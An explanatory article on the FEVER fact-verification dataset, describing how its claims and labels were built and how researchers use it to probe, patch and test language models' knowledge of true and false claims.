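# FEVER as a test set for studying how language models represent claims

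## What FEVER contains and how a model's representation of a claim is studied

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) is a collection of 185,445 short English claims about people, places, films, companies and other subjects with Wikipedia pages. Each claim is labeled SUPPORTED if Wikipedia backs it, REFUTED if Wikipedia contradicts it, or NOT ENOUGH INFO (NEI) if Wikipedia does neither. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) introduced the collection in *FEVER* as a test for automatic fact-checkers, programs that search for text relevant to a claim and give a verdict. Earlier datasets mostly held a few hundred claims or lacked evidence that a program could use.

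Researchers have since used the claims to study language models as well. They feed a claim to a model and examine the numbers it computes while processing the sentence, to learn whether those numbers differ between true and false claims and whether the difference affects the model's answer. Several choices that Thorne and colleagues made for fact-checking matter a good deal for this research.

### From a Wikipedia sentence to a labelled claim

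Thorne and colleagues built FEVER from Wikipedia as it stood in June 2017. They took 5,000 of the most visited pages and the pages those link to, about 50,000 in all, and sampled sentences from the introductions. An annotator received one of these sentences at random and wrote several claims from it, each stating a single fact about the page's subject.

Along with the sentence, the annotator saw a "dictionary", which listed the terms hyperlinked in the sentence and the first sentence of each linked page. This was a compromise, because claims written from the sentence alone would have been close paraphrases of it and trivial to check, while claims written from an annotator's general knowledge might have been impossible to check against Wikipedia.

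Take a sentence from the page on India that lists its neighbours by land: Pakistan on one side, China, Nepal and Bhutan on another, Myanmar and Bangladesh on a third. One claim that came out of it is "India borders 6 countries", which just counts the list. Another places India between Pakistan and Burma, which follows from the compass directions. A third says that India shares a border with the world's most populous country, and for that the annotator needed the dictionary entry on China. (It was true in 2017. India has since overtaken China, a reminder that every label has a date.)

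The annotators then rewrote their claims using six types of change, called mutations. The table shows the guidelines' example of each type for the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK," with the spelling tidied, next to the same type of mutation applied to "India borders 6 countries." The India versions are illustrations, not rows of FEVER. The last column gives the label that the evidence would justify.

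| Mutation | Example in the guidelines | Same operation on the India claim | Label for the India version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. | Six countries share a land border with India. | SUPPORTED |
| Negation | Obama has never been to the UK before. | India has no land borders. | REFUTED |
| Substitution of something similar | Barack Obama visited France. | India borders 9 countries. | REFUTED |
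| Substitution of something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. | India has lent money to 6 countries. | NEI, unless some other page settles it |
| More specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. | India borders 6 countries, one of them a kingdom. | SUPPORTED, with a second sentence from the page on Bhutan |
| More general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. | India has land borders. | SUPPORTED |

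The type of mutation doesn't determine a claim's label. A paraphrase or generalization of a true claim stays true, and a proper negation of it is false. But a substitution can turn one true claim into another, since Obama has visited both France and the UK, and a more specific claim can end up with any of the three labels. In trials, most annotators negated claims by simply inserting "not". Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to highlight the word and discourage this, because such a habit makes it possible to guess a claim's label from its wording.

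Labelling was a separate task. The annotator saw the claim and knew which page it came from, but didn't see the original sentence. The interface showed the introduction of that page and of the pages it links to, and the annotator could add any other Wikipedia page by its URL. For SUPPORTED and REFUTED, the annotator had to select the sentences that justify the verdict. Those sentences were supposed to give a reader strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim on their own, without any personal knowledge.

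Under this standard, an NEI claim can be true, false or unknowable. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but people can hold two citizenships, so the advice was to choose NEI unless a more explicit sentence turned up. A copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, includes the NEI claim "David Schwimmer watched Big Nothing." Schwimmer starred in that film and has very probably seen it, but an encyclopedia has no reason to say so.

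The other two labels, SUPPORTED and REFUTED, are also relative to the source. Thorne and colleagues avoided TRUE and FALSE because they didn't regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. Most studies of language models' internals treat SUPPORTED as "true" and REFUTED as "false" without saying so. That is usually harmless for a claim about who directed a film, though some labels are debatable or wrong. When five annotators each labelled the same 7,506 claims, their agreement was 0.68 by Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

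### Sizes, lengths and evidence

Thorne and colleagues divided the claims so that all those written from one Wikipedia page are in the same set. A system trained on claims about India's borders therefore won't be tested on other claims from the same page.

| Set | SUPPORTED | REFUTED | NEI | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 | 145,449 |
| Development | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 9,999 |
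| Test | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 9,999 |
| Reserved for a competition | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 | 19,998 |

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues ran the competition in 2018, using the reserved claims as a blind test. Their paper, *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), lists 6,666 development claims per label, the size of the original development and test sets combined. This is why the literature gives two different sizes for the "development set".

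About 55% of the claims in the training set are SUPPORTED, and the share rises to 73% when researchers drop the NEI claims, as many do. The other sets are balanced because the organizers randomly discarded claims from the more common classes.

The standard version of FEVER on Hugging Face repeats a claim for every evidence sentence attached to it. As a result, Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "fever"* lists 311,431 training rows, more than twice the number of training claims. A variant of the loading script on Hugging Face, modified in 2023 by Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI, repeats claims in the same way and also drops the NEI claims. Sampling rows at random will over-represent claims with a lot of evidence. Worse, making a fresh random split of the rows will put copies of the same claim on both sides of it. Keeping one row per claim before doing anything else prevents both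 problems.

Claims average 9.4 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). Most need only one sentence of evidence, but 16.82% need several sentences combined, and 12.15% need sentences from more than one page. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA needs a sentence from one page to show that the riots took place in Los Angeles County and a sentence from another to show that this county is the most populous. Such claims are called multi-hop.

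### The original score

A fact-checking system that guesses labels well without finding the evidence isn't much use to anyone who wants to know why a claim is wrong. The FEVER score therefore gives a point for a claim only if two conditions hold:

- the system's label is correct, and
- the label is NEI, or the sentences that the system returns include at least one complete set of evidence that annotators recorded.

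A system earns no point for the Rodney King claim if it answers SUPPORTED but returns only the sentence about the riots. Where annotators recorded several alternative sets of evidence, returning any one of them is enough. The score is the share of claims for which the system earns the point.

The evidence requirement greatly lowered the score of the first system that Thorne and colleagues built. The system looked up five pages, picked five sentences from them and passed these with the claim to a classifier. It chose the right label for 50.91% of test claims, but its FEVER score was 31.87%. Thorne and colleagues pointed out that a system that always answers NEI would score higher, at 33.33% on a balanced test, because NEI needs no evidence. The winner of the 2018 competition reached a FEVER score of 64.21%, with the right label on 68.21% of claims.

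Studies of a language model's internals rarely use this score because most of them give the model only the claim and don't ask it for evidence.

### What a language model computes from a claim

Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis (2020), in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification*, print a FEVER claim that makes a convenient running example: "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books." Rogue is a superhero associated with the X-Men. The label is REFUTED, and the evidence is a sentence saying that Rogue appears in American comic books from Marvel. (A strict reader could object, on the Shakira principle, that a character can appear in both.)

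**Tokens and layers.** A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rare name may be several, so a model's token count for a claim can differ from the count in FEVER's statistics. The Rogue claim, for example, might be seven tokens, counting the full stop. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. Each layer updates a token's list using that list and those of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt ends by asking whether the claim is true, the model's answer comes from these probabilities.

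**Hidden states.** A hidden state is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. Aiersilan (2026) ran three models on FEVER claims in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Counting the lists that enter the first layer, a seven-token claim produces 7 × 33 = 231 hidden states, or nearly a million numbers.

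Of these, researchers usually look at the last token. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "Rogue" is the same whether the claim goes on to mention Canadian comic books or American ones. Only the hidden state at the last token can reflect the whole sentence. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to read the state at the end of the prompt: the model has not generated anything yet, so the reading can't pick up traces of an answer.

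**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts some property of the text. To build one for FEVER, a researcher runs the model on a few hundred or a few thousand claims and saves the hidden state at the last token of each claim, at layer 17 for example. The researcher trains the classifier to separate SUPPORTED from REFUTED and tests it on claims not used in training. The language model doesn't change. If the probe classifies the Rogue claim and most other unseen claims correctly, then layer 17 contains information that separates the labels. Repeating this for every layer shows where in the model the information appears.

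The most common probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, which measures how far the state lies along one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers call a direction a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* treats that as a separate question. For example, the number of letters in a claim might be readable from a hidden state without affecting whether the model answers "true" or "false".

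To find out what information the model uses, a researcher has to intervene in its computation. Activation patching does this with two runs. In the first, the model reads "Rogue appears in American comic books" with a request to say whether this is true, and the researcher saves its hidden states. In the second, the model reads the same text with "Canadian" in place of "American". The researcher replaces the hidden state at one token and layer, such as "Canadian" after layer 10, with the one saved at "American" after the same layer, then lets the computation continue.

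If the answer moves from "false" towards "true", the state at that spot carried something that later layers use to produce the answer. If the answer doesn't change, either that state didn't matter or the relevant information also reached the answer by another route. Repeating the swap for each token at each layer maps where it changes the answer. The method works best when the two sentences line up token by token, so replacing a word makes a better pair than rewriting the sentence thoroughly.

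### Two ways to keep score

A probe usually gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for claims it rates as more likely true. Accuracy depends on the cutoff score used to separate true from false. AUROC, which needs no cutoff, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

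This example uses real FEVER claims, taken from copies on Hugging Face, and invented scores. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "The Matrix was written and directed by the Wachowskis" and 0.4 to "Earth is a planet", both SUPPORTED. It gives 0.6 to the Rogue claim and 0.2 to "Paul Feig is Chinese", both REFUTED. There are four ways to pair a true claim with a false one, and the probe ranks every pair correctly except Earth and Rogue, so its AUROC is 0.75. But with a threshold of 0.5, the probe misclassifies both the Earth and Rogue claims, so its accuracy is 50%.

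The same gap shows up in practice. Aiersilan reports an AUROC of 0.955 for a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for FEVER claims, but an accuracy of 0.858 at a threshold of 0.5. Both are correct descriptions of the experiment, and the first sounds a lot better. (The experiment capped FEVER at 400 items and held out a fifth for testing, so each figure rests on about 80 claims per split.)

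Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal class sizes by averaging the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false claims. On FEVER's training set without NEI, a classifier that always answers SUPPORTED is right 73% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% on SUPPORTED claims and 0% on REFUTED claims. With all three labels, its balanced accuracy is 33%. A study that samples from the training set and reports plain accuracy should therefore also report what always answering SUPPORTED would have scored.

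### What FEVER offers, and three questions to keep apart

Many other collections of true and false sentences exist, and some are much tidier than FEVER. One of Aiersilan's other test sets contains pairs of statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets that differ in a single item. This makes the comparison clean, but a probe that succeeds on four sentence patterns may have learned something specific to them. FEVER's claims cover far more subjects, and people wrote them in their own words.

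FEVER's claims are also convenient to feed to a model. The guidelines told annotators to name the subject instead of writing "he" or "the country", so a claim makes sense on its own. They also told annotators to avoid hedges such as "might be" or "it is reported that". Claims are short enough for a researcher to inspect every token, and there are enough of them to form large groups when sorted by length or structure. People assigned the labels after looking up the facts, so the labels don't reflect any model's opinion.

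FEVER's most unusual feature is its linked evidence. A researcher can show a model a claim alone or with the sentences that settle it, and compare the results. Thorne and Vlachos (2021), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, also released the original, unmutated facts behind about 65,000 SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims, as reference answers for systems that correct false claims. Someone planning a patching experiment can use this data to look up the true sentence that a false claim was made from, although not every pair will line up token by token.

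With this material a researcher can ask at least three different things, and published results are easy to misread when they run together.

The direct way to find out whether the model knows the fact is a closed-book test, in which the model is given the Rogue claim without evidence and asked whether it is true. A correct answer must come from what the model learned in training, a lucky guess, or the claim's phrasing, and one claim isn't enough to determine which. The evidence that the model knows the fact is stronger if it also rejects paraphrases of the claim and names Marvel when asked who publishes Rogue.

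A probe measures whether a model's hidden states carry a claim's label, which they can do even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. If certain words appear more often in FEVER's false claims than in its true ones, a probe can use those words to score well even on subjects the model has learned nothing about. The hidden states can also separate true from false when the model gives the wrong answer. For this reason, *LUMOS* (2026) uses probes to measure retained knowledge without depending on the model's final output. It pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer, trains a probe at every layer, picks the best layer by AUROC on a development set, and reports the average score that the probe then gives to correct answers. Calling the result "knowledge" assumes that the probe responds to the fact and not to some other difference between right and wrong answers, an assumption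 that needs checking with FEVER.

Even when the prompt contains evidence, a model may answer without using it. Suppose a model sees the Rogue claim together with the sentence about American comic books and answers REFUTED. It may have compared the two, but it may equally have remembered who publishes Rogue or reacted to the claim's wording. Changing the evidence while keeping the claim the same can separate these explanations. Given an invented sentence that describes Rogue as a character in Canadian comic books, a model that relies on the evidence should switch to SUPPORTED, while one that relies on memory or the claim's wording will still answer REFUTED.

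*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports this kind of test on FEVER with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained further on 50,000 examples. In one version, the classifier that predicts the label could draw only on the part of the input containing the evidence, and it was right about 44% of the time. Swapping the evidence while keeping the claim affected its prediction, which followed the new evidence in about 46% of cases and stuck with the original label in about 23%. These percentages are probably a poor guide to current models, which are vastly larger.

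A second model, a four-layer network trained from scratch on the same examples, learned to predict labels from the claims almost perfectly but struggled to predict them from the evidence. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the version with access to the claim, but would have learned very little from it about whether the network can check a sentence against a source.

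## Judging FEVER claims from memory, and what a label says about knowledge

Since at least 2020, researchers have run closed-book tests on FEVER, in which a model gets the claim and no evidence. The scores don't measure how much factual knowledge a model has, because a FEVER label records what Wikipedia's text supported in 2017, and a model can match or miss that label for reasons that have little to do with the fact.

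### Filling in a missing word

Lee, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models as Fact Checkers?*, used BERT, a language model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They picked 50 FEVER claims at random and had two people check each one with nothing but BERT, in three steps:

1. Hide one word of the claim. "Thomas Jefferson founded the University of Virginia after retiring" loses the word "Virginia".
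2. Take the word that BERT rates as most probable for the gap.
3. If it matches the hidden word, call the claim SUPPORTED. If it doesn't, call the claim REFUTED.

The two people averaged 55%. They could choose which word to hide, and both already knew FEVER. That score is hard to judge because the procedure can't output NEI, and Lee and colleagues don't say whether any of the 50 claims were NEI. In FEVER as a whole, about half the claims are SUPPORTED and a quarter are NEI. On a sample with those proportions, the best possible score would be about 74%, and always answering SUPPORTED would score 50%. Without the NEI claims, always answering SUPPORTED would score 68%, which is higher than the two people's average.

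The mistakes are more informative than the score. For "Tim Roth was born in 1961", with the year hidden, BERT filled in "London". It filled in a city or country in every test claim of this form, because Wikipedia usually gives birth years in brackets after a name and uses "was born in" for places. For "Chile is a country", with "country" hidden, it filled in "democracy". Both completions are true, but the method counts them as refutations.

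Lee and colleagues then automated the procedure. Their program hid whichever name or date came last in the claim, used BERT to fill the gap, and passed the completed sentence and the claim to a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. A small classifier trained on FEVER's labels converted that model's output into one of the three labels. This method was right 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A classifier trained directly on BERT's hidden states scored 38%. Training BERT along with the classifier raised the score to 57%, but that version was also the most able to learn patterns in FEVER's wording.

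### Asking larger models outright

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, dropped the masking. The prompt contained 15 labeled claims, five for each label, followed by a new claim. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict the verdict from the probabilities the model gave to the three labels.

Gopher got 50% with all three labels and 78% when it only had to separate SUPPORTED from REFUTED. Both figures improved with model size, but performance at separating REFUTED from NEI stopped improving at around a billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* attributes this to models not reliably recognizing when they lack information, and so treating a lack of information as a contradiction.

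Two years later, *An Empirical Study of Using ChatGPT for Fact Verification Task* (Chakraborty, Kulkarni and Li, 2023) tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, on FEVER's claims without giving it labelled examples. The study compared three prompts of its own and one by Hoes and colleagues in which the only answer options are "true" and "false".

| What the prompt asks for | Three labels, test set | SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims only, development set |
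| --- | --- | --- |
| A label | 51.1% | 55.1% |
| Evidence, then a label | 51.5% | 68.8% |
| Five questions about the claim with answers, then a label | 74.4% | 85.6% |
| "True" or "false" (Hoes and colleagues) | not tested | 80.3% |

Every row tests gpt-3.5-turbo with the same training, so what it has learned about these claims doesn't change, yet its score in the last column ranges from 55% to 86%. One reason may be that the first three prompts offer NEI as an option even where no claim has that label, so a cautious answer counts as an error. Whatever the reason, a low closed-book score is weak evidence that a model lacks the facts.

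Chakraborty and colleagues also classified 200 of the errors the model made with the five-question prompt. The model got a fact wrong in only 16% of them. In 48%, it answered its own questions correctly and then gave the wrong verdict. For the claim "Heaven Can Wait came out after Here Comes Mr. Jordan", it dated Heaven Can Wait to 1943 and Here Comes Mr. Jordan to 1941, but answered REFUTED.

The model could also be right for a bad reason. The claim "Rick Yune was on a series that cancelled on December 12" is labeled SUPPORTED. The model agreed and was scored as correct, but it cited Yune's work on *Altered Carbon*, which first aired in 2018, after the annotators had finished with the June 2017 text.

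### Newer models on FEVER's relatives

The 74% figure is from 2023, and closed-book FEVER scores for 2025 and 2026 models are hard to find, so 74% shouldn't be read as a limit. The nearest recent tests use three similar datasets. FEVEROUS includes evidence from Wikipedia's tables, HOVER consists of multi-hop claims, and ClimateFEVER links real claims about the climate to Wikipedia passages.

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave these claims to five open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. None is close to the strongest models of late 2026. The models chose between SUPPORTED and REFUTED, first from the claim alone and then with the evidence. The table gives the range across the five models. The balanced accuracy is calculated from the recalls the paper reports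 for each label.

| Dataset | Accuracy, claim alone | Balanced accuracy, claim alone | Accuracy with evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HOVER | 53–64% | 55.5–59% | 61–65% |
| FEVEROUS | 61–64% | 60.5–62.5% | 76–82% |
| ClimateFEVER | 72–83% | 73.5–77.5% | 79–85% |

Always choosing the more common label would score about 72% on ClimateFEVER, so it may not be the easiest dataset, even though it looks that way. On HOVER, the models did poorly even when given the evidence, so their low scores from memory may reflect trouble combining facts as much as missing facts.

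On FEVEROUS, the best guide to FEVER of the three, Llama 3.1 had the same accuracy, 62%, with 8 billion parameters as with 70 billion. But the larger model recognized 91% of the false claims and only 34% of the true ones, while the smaller one recognized 67% and 55%. A researcher who tested only false claims would have concluded that the larger model knew far more.

A model can reject a false FEVER claim without knowing the relevant fact. It might reject "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books" because it knows about Marvel, but also because Canadian comic books are rare or because it rejects most claims. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) therefore leaves out false claims when it checks what a model knows. It also requires the model to pass two tests on each true claim, one of which is to fill in a hidden value. Only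 0.4% of its claims, which come from large statistical tables, passed both. The share would surely be higher for FEVER, whose claims are about much better-known things, but it can't be worked out from a true-or-false score.

### What NEI asks of a model

A closed-book model can't see Wikipedia's text, so to answer NotEnoughInfo (NEI) correctly it has to predict what Wikipedia left out. Knowing whether the claim is true may not help.

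"Tilda Swinton is a vegan" is an NEI claim. gpt-3.5-turbo answered SUPPORTED when asked for a label. It gave the same answer when asked for evidence first, and quoted Swinton confirming the claim in a 2019 interview with British Vogue. Under the five-question prompt, it wrote that there was no evidence that Swinton had ever publicly confirmed it, and answered NEI. The quotation and the denial can't both be right, and only the NEI answer was scored as correct. But if the interview is real, a model that had read it would have good grounds to call the claim true, and that answer would be scored as wrong on FEVER.

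Gopher's trouble with NEI has two possible explanations. The model may fail to detect when it lacks information, as *Scaling Language Models* suggests. Or it may often give a reasonable answer to a claim that the annotators, following their instructions, declined to settle. For example, "Shakira is Canadian" is labeled NEI because dual citizenship is possible, but most people would answer "false", just as a model might. The second explanation would also explain why larger models did no better, since storing more facts about Shakira doesn't help a model predict how strict the annotators were supposed to be.

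The annotators' strictness is debatable in places. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) discusses the claim that *Marnie* was directed by someone who was "The Master of Nothing", which is labelled NEI. The evidence shows that Alfred Hitchcock directed the film and was known as "The Master of Suspense". A model answered REFUTED, and on inspection the evidence seemed to support that answer. One could reply, as in the Shakira example, that a director may have two nicknames, but that argument is not very convincing here.

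A model can score much lower on ClimateFEVER when it has more labels to choose from. In the two-label test by Bernardelle and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 83% from claims alone. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model with four labels, adding NEI and a label for conflicting evidence, and it scored 24%, the same as guessing. The labels aren't the only difference, because the prompts also differed, and Usmanova and colleagues scored pairs of claims and evidence while Bernardelle and colleagues scored whole claims. Even so, neither score alone is a good measure of what the model knows about the climate.

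NEI causes a different problem when researchers compare a closed-book score with a score that includes evidence. FEVER has no evidence for its NEI claims, so researchers have to supply a substitute. Gopher's evaluation used random Wikipedia sentences. Gopher scored 50% without evidence, and with evidence it did about as well as a specially trained system that reached 88%. Part of that gain may come from detecting that a sentence is unrelated to the claim.

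*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) shows how heavily a classifier can rely on such a shortcut. A simple word-counting classifier was trained on a FEVER subset in which a placeholder stood in for the missing evidence. It scored 1.000 on NEI claims with the placeholder and 0.000 when they were paired with a random or closely related sentence.

Studies of knowledge usually drop the NEI claims. These claims can still help test whether a model behaves differently when its sources neither support nor refute a claim, as long as the study doesn't count "true" or "false" answers as errors.

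### Labels from 2017 about famous subjects

The remaining labels can be out of date. "Andrea Pirlo plays for the Italian national team" is labeled SUPPORTED. Given the five-question prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo wrote that Pirlo had retired from the team in 2015 and answered REFUTED, which is scored as an error against the FEVER label. If the date is right, the claim was already false when the annotators saw it. They presumably labeled it SUPPORTED because a Wikipedia sentence could still be read as supporting it.

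Other claims have become false since 2017, such as the one about India bordering the world's most populous country.

Claims whose labels may expire are fairly easy to recognize. They describe a current job, team, record or ranking, or state that someone has never done something. The label on "Damon Albarn's debut album was released in 2011" is safer, because the album came out in 2014 and that date won't change. NEI labels can also expire, when somebody adds the missing sentence to Wikipedia.

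In 2023 the effect was small. Time-sensitive claims were one of four minor categories that together made up less than 8% of the errors Chakraborty and colleagues sorted. The effect has probably grown, but how much is unclear without relabelling a sample. Researchers can remove time-sensitive claims or add "as of June 2017" to the prompt. Systems that search the web have the same problem, so in *OpenFC* Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give every claim a cutoff date and discard search results published after it.

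FEVER's subjects are also unusually well known. The popular pages behind its claims make up less than 1% of the 5.4 million in the Wikipedia snapshot distributed with FEVER. The rest of the web also has the most training text about these subjects. If a model judges 85% of FEVER's claims correctly, that is evidence of its accuracy on actors, countries and hit films, but not a reason to expect the same rate on less well-known subjects, such as a village in Bhutan.

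### Has the model seen the answers?

Almost any language model will have been trained on Wikipedia. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, looked for traces of this in seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1. They had each model write a short passage about a claim from memory, removed sentences that repeated the claim, and checked whether any remaining sentence followed from the evidence that FEVER's annotators recorded. For FEVER, 68.5% to 83.5% of the passages contained such a sentence, depending on the model and the prompt.

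The test is lenient. If the evidence says that Rogue appears in American comic books from Marvel, then "Rogue is a comic book character" follows from it and counts as a match, even though it doesn't help settle the claim about Canada. The percentages are best read as the share of claims for which a model could produce a relevant, correct statement.

Yoon and colleagues call this leakage, and it is a problem for their purpose. They were studying a search technique in which a model writes an imaginary document to help find a real one, and the test isn't fair if the model already remembers the real one. For a closed-book test, the same finding is almost reassuring, because the test measures stored knowledge, and a model learns who publishes Rogue by reading about Marvel.

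A model could also memorize FEVER itself. The claims and labels have been public since 2018 in an easily copied form, so a later model may have trained on the Rogue claim next to the word REFUTED. It could then answer correctly without using any knowledge of comic books. Yoon and colleagues' method can't detect this because it looks for the content of the evidence, not the labels.

FEVER's doubtful labels can help show whether a model has memorized the dataset. A model that has learned about football but hasn't memorized FEVER should reject the Pirlo claim. If a model answers SUPPORTED to this and many other outdated claims, and also calls "Shakira is Canadian" unsettled, it may have memorized the labels. Paraphrasing the claims also helps, because a model is more likely to fail on new wording if it memorized the label than if it learned the fact, though this won't separate the two cases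 perfectly.

### How good the labels are

Thorne and colleagues checked their annotators' work in several ways, and the results look inconsistent until one sees what each of them measured.

Five people labelling the same claims separately reached an agreement of 0.68 by Fleiss's kappa. With FEVER's mix of labels, this means two annotators choose the same label for roughly 80% of claims, which is lower than the 85% that models score on the test. But when Thorne and colleagues checked 227 finished examples against their own guidelines, they found that only 4 (1.8%) had the wrong label. They judged 91.2% of the examples fully correct, and in most of the others the label was right but the recorded sentences weren't enough to prove it.

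The gap probably exists because many claims have more than one defensible label. Five people will disagree about the Shakira claim, while someone reviewing a finished label may accept either choice. For knowledge tests, this suggests that few labels flatly contradict the evidence and that much of the disagreement is about where NEI begins. Usmanova and colleagues also found, on four other datasets, that the border between REFUTED and NEI was a common source of ambiguous labels.

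To check the evidence, expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia, with no time limit, for every sentence that bears on a claim. The ordinary annotators, who were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim, had found 72.36% of these sentences. Most of the omissions were harmless. For example, an expert added 34 sentences for "Akshay Kumar is an actor", mainly from lists of films, but far fewer are enough to verify the claim. Omissions are more worrying for NEI claims, because a single missed sentence is enough to make that label wrong.

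Wikipedia pages also sometimes contradict each other. When Thorne and colleagues examined their first system's errors, they found one page that ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another that ranked it 42nd.

### Real-world claims, and claims that a model writes itself

People wrote FEVER's claims specifically to be checked. AVeriTeC, a 2023 dataset, uses claims that were already in circulation and that professional fact-checkers had examined. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), AVeriTeC's evidence consists of questions and answers and has to predate the claim, and a fourth label covers conflicting evidence.

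Fact-checkers spend their time on claims that look doubtful, so most claims in AVeriTeC are labelled refuted. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) drew 100 claims with the same mix of labels as AVeriTeC, and 66 were refuted. Always answering "refuted" would score 66% on that sample.

That number affects how to interpret the closed-book results in Usmanova and colleagues. Llama 3.1's accuracy on AVeriTeC was 31% with 8 billion parameters and 64% with 70 billion. The larger model may simply have answered "refuted" more often, so the gap doesn't show that it knows twice as much. Adding retrieved evidence raised the larger model's accuracy to 71%, but its macro-F1, which averages the scores for the four labels with equal weight, stayed at 43%.

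The effect of claim type is clearer with a stronger model. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports how well OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranks true claims above false ones, using two measures on which 100 is perfect. It scored over 99 on both for formulaic statements about cities, 85 and 92 on PopQA, a set about little-known subjects, and 77 and 83 on AVeriTeC. Obscure subjects evidently make claims harder to judge, but AVeriTeC was harder still, even though many of its claims are about famous people and events. Political claims often depend on context and on what a speaker meant, which a model can't determine just by recalling facts.

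All these tests are limited to claims that the model didn't choose. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) tested claims that the model produced itself. They had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia from memory, starting with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush. The model then wrote articles on the subjects named in that article, and repeated the process until it had written about a million articles. They split a sample of these into single claims and had another language model check each claim against Wikipedia and selected websites.

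In a random sample, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% impossible to verify. The mix changes with distance from the starting article:

| Links from the starting article | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

FEVER's claims come from pages like those in the top row. In the lower rows, the share of claims that the evidence contradicts hardly changes, but the share that it doesn't settle grows. The model may know things there that no source in the audit covers, or it may be inventing plausible details. Saeed and Razniewski say that they can't distinguish these possibilities from the evidence. The low rate of refuted claims is also less impressive than it looks, because sources will rarely contradict an invented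 detail about an obscure person.

The label a claim gets can depend on the source used to check it. Of the ten claims checked in the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four and neither supported nor refuted the other six. When Saeed and Razniewski added their selected websites, five of those six became supported, though the model had not changed. In a dataset with FEVER's rules, those five claims would have stayed NEI permanently.

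GPT-5-mini has an advantage when it writes an article, because it can leave out whatever it is unsure of, whereas with a FEVER claim it has to judge a detail that someone else picked. However, the model may still recognize a fact that it left out of an article.

### Comparing two models on the same claims

Many researchers want to compare models or layers rather than count the facts a model knows. For example, they may want to know whether layer 20 separates true from false claims better than layer 10. They can argue that bad labels matter much less for these comparisons, because both models or layers are scored against the same labels.

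Random labelling mistakes shrink the gap between two models' scores but leave the better model ahead, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Suppose each claim has one of two labels, and a share *e* of the claims is mislabelled at random. A model that judges a share *a* of the claims correctly will match the label on *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* of them, because on a mislabelled claim a right answer counts as wrong and a wrong answer counts as right. The observed gap between two models is therefore the true gap times (1 − 2*e*). With 1.8% of labels wrong, a true gap of 10 points becomes 9.6, and with 10% wrong it becomes 8.

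The calculation assumes that the mistakes affect both models equally. Outdated labels affect them unequally if one model was trained on more recent text. For example, a newer model that has learned that India has overtaken China in population would be marked wrong for it. Contamination also affects them unequally if only one model trained on FEVER. Comparing two layers of a single model is safer because they share the same training text and prompt, but one layer might still carry memorized labels and the other the facts.

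Small differences in score may also be due to chance. Pavlíček and colleagues gave a 9-billion-parameter model evidence along with each of 293 claims, then repeated the test with identical requests. The verdict changed for 20 claims. On the 100 FEVER claims, five verdicts switched between right and wrong, but the total score moved by only one point because the changes nearly cancelled out.

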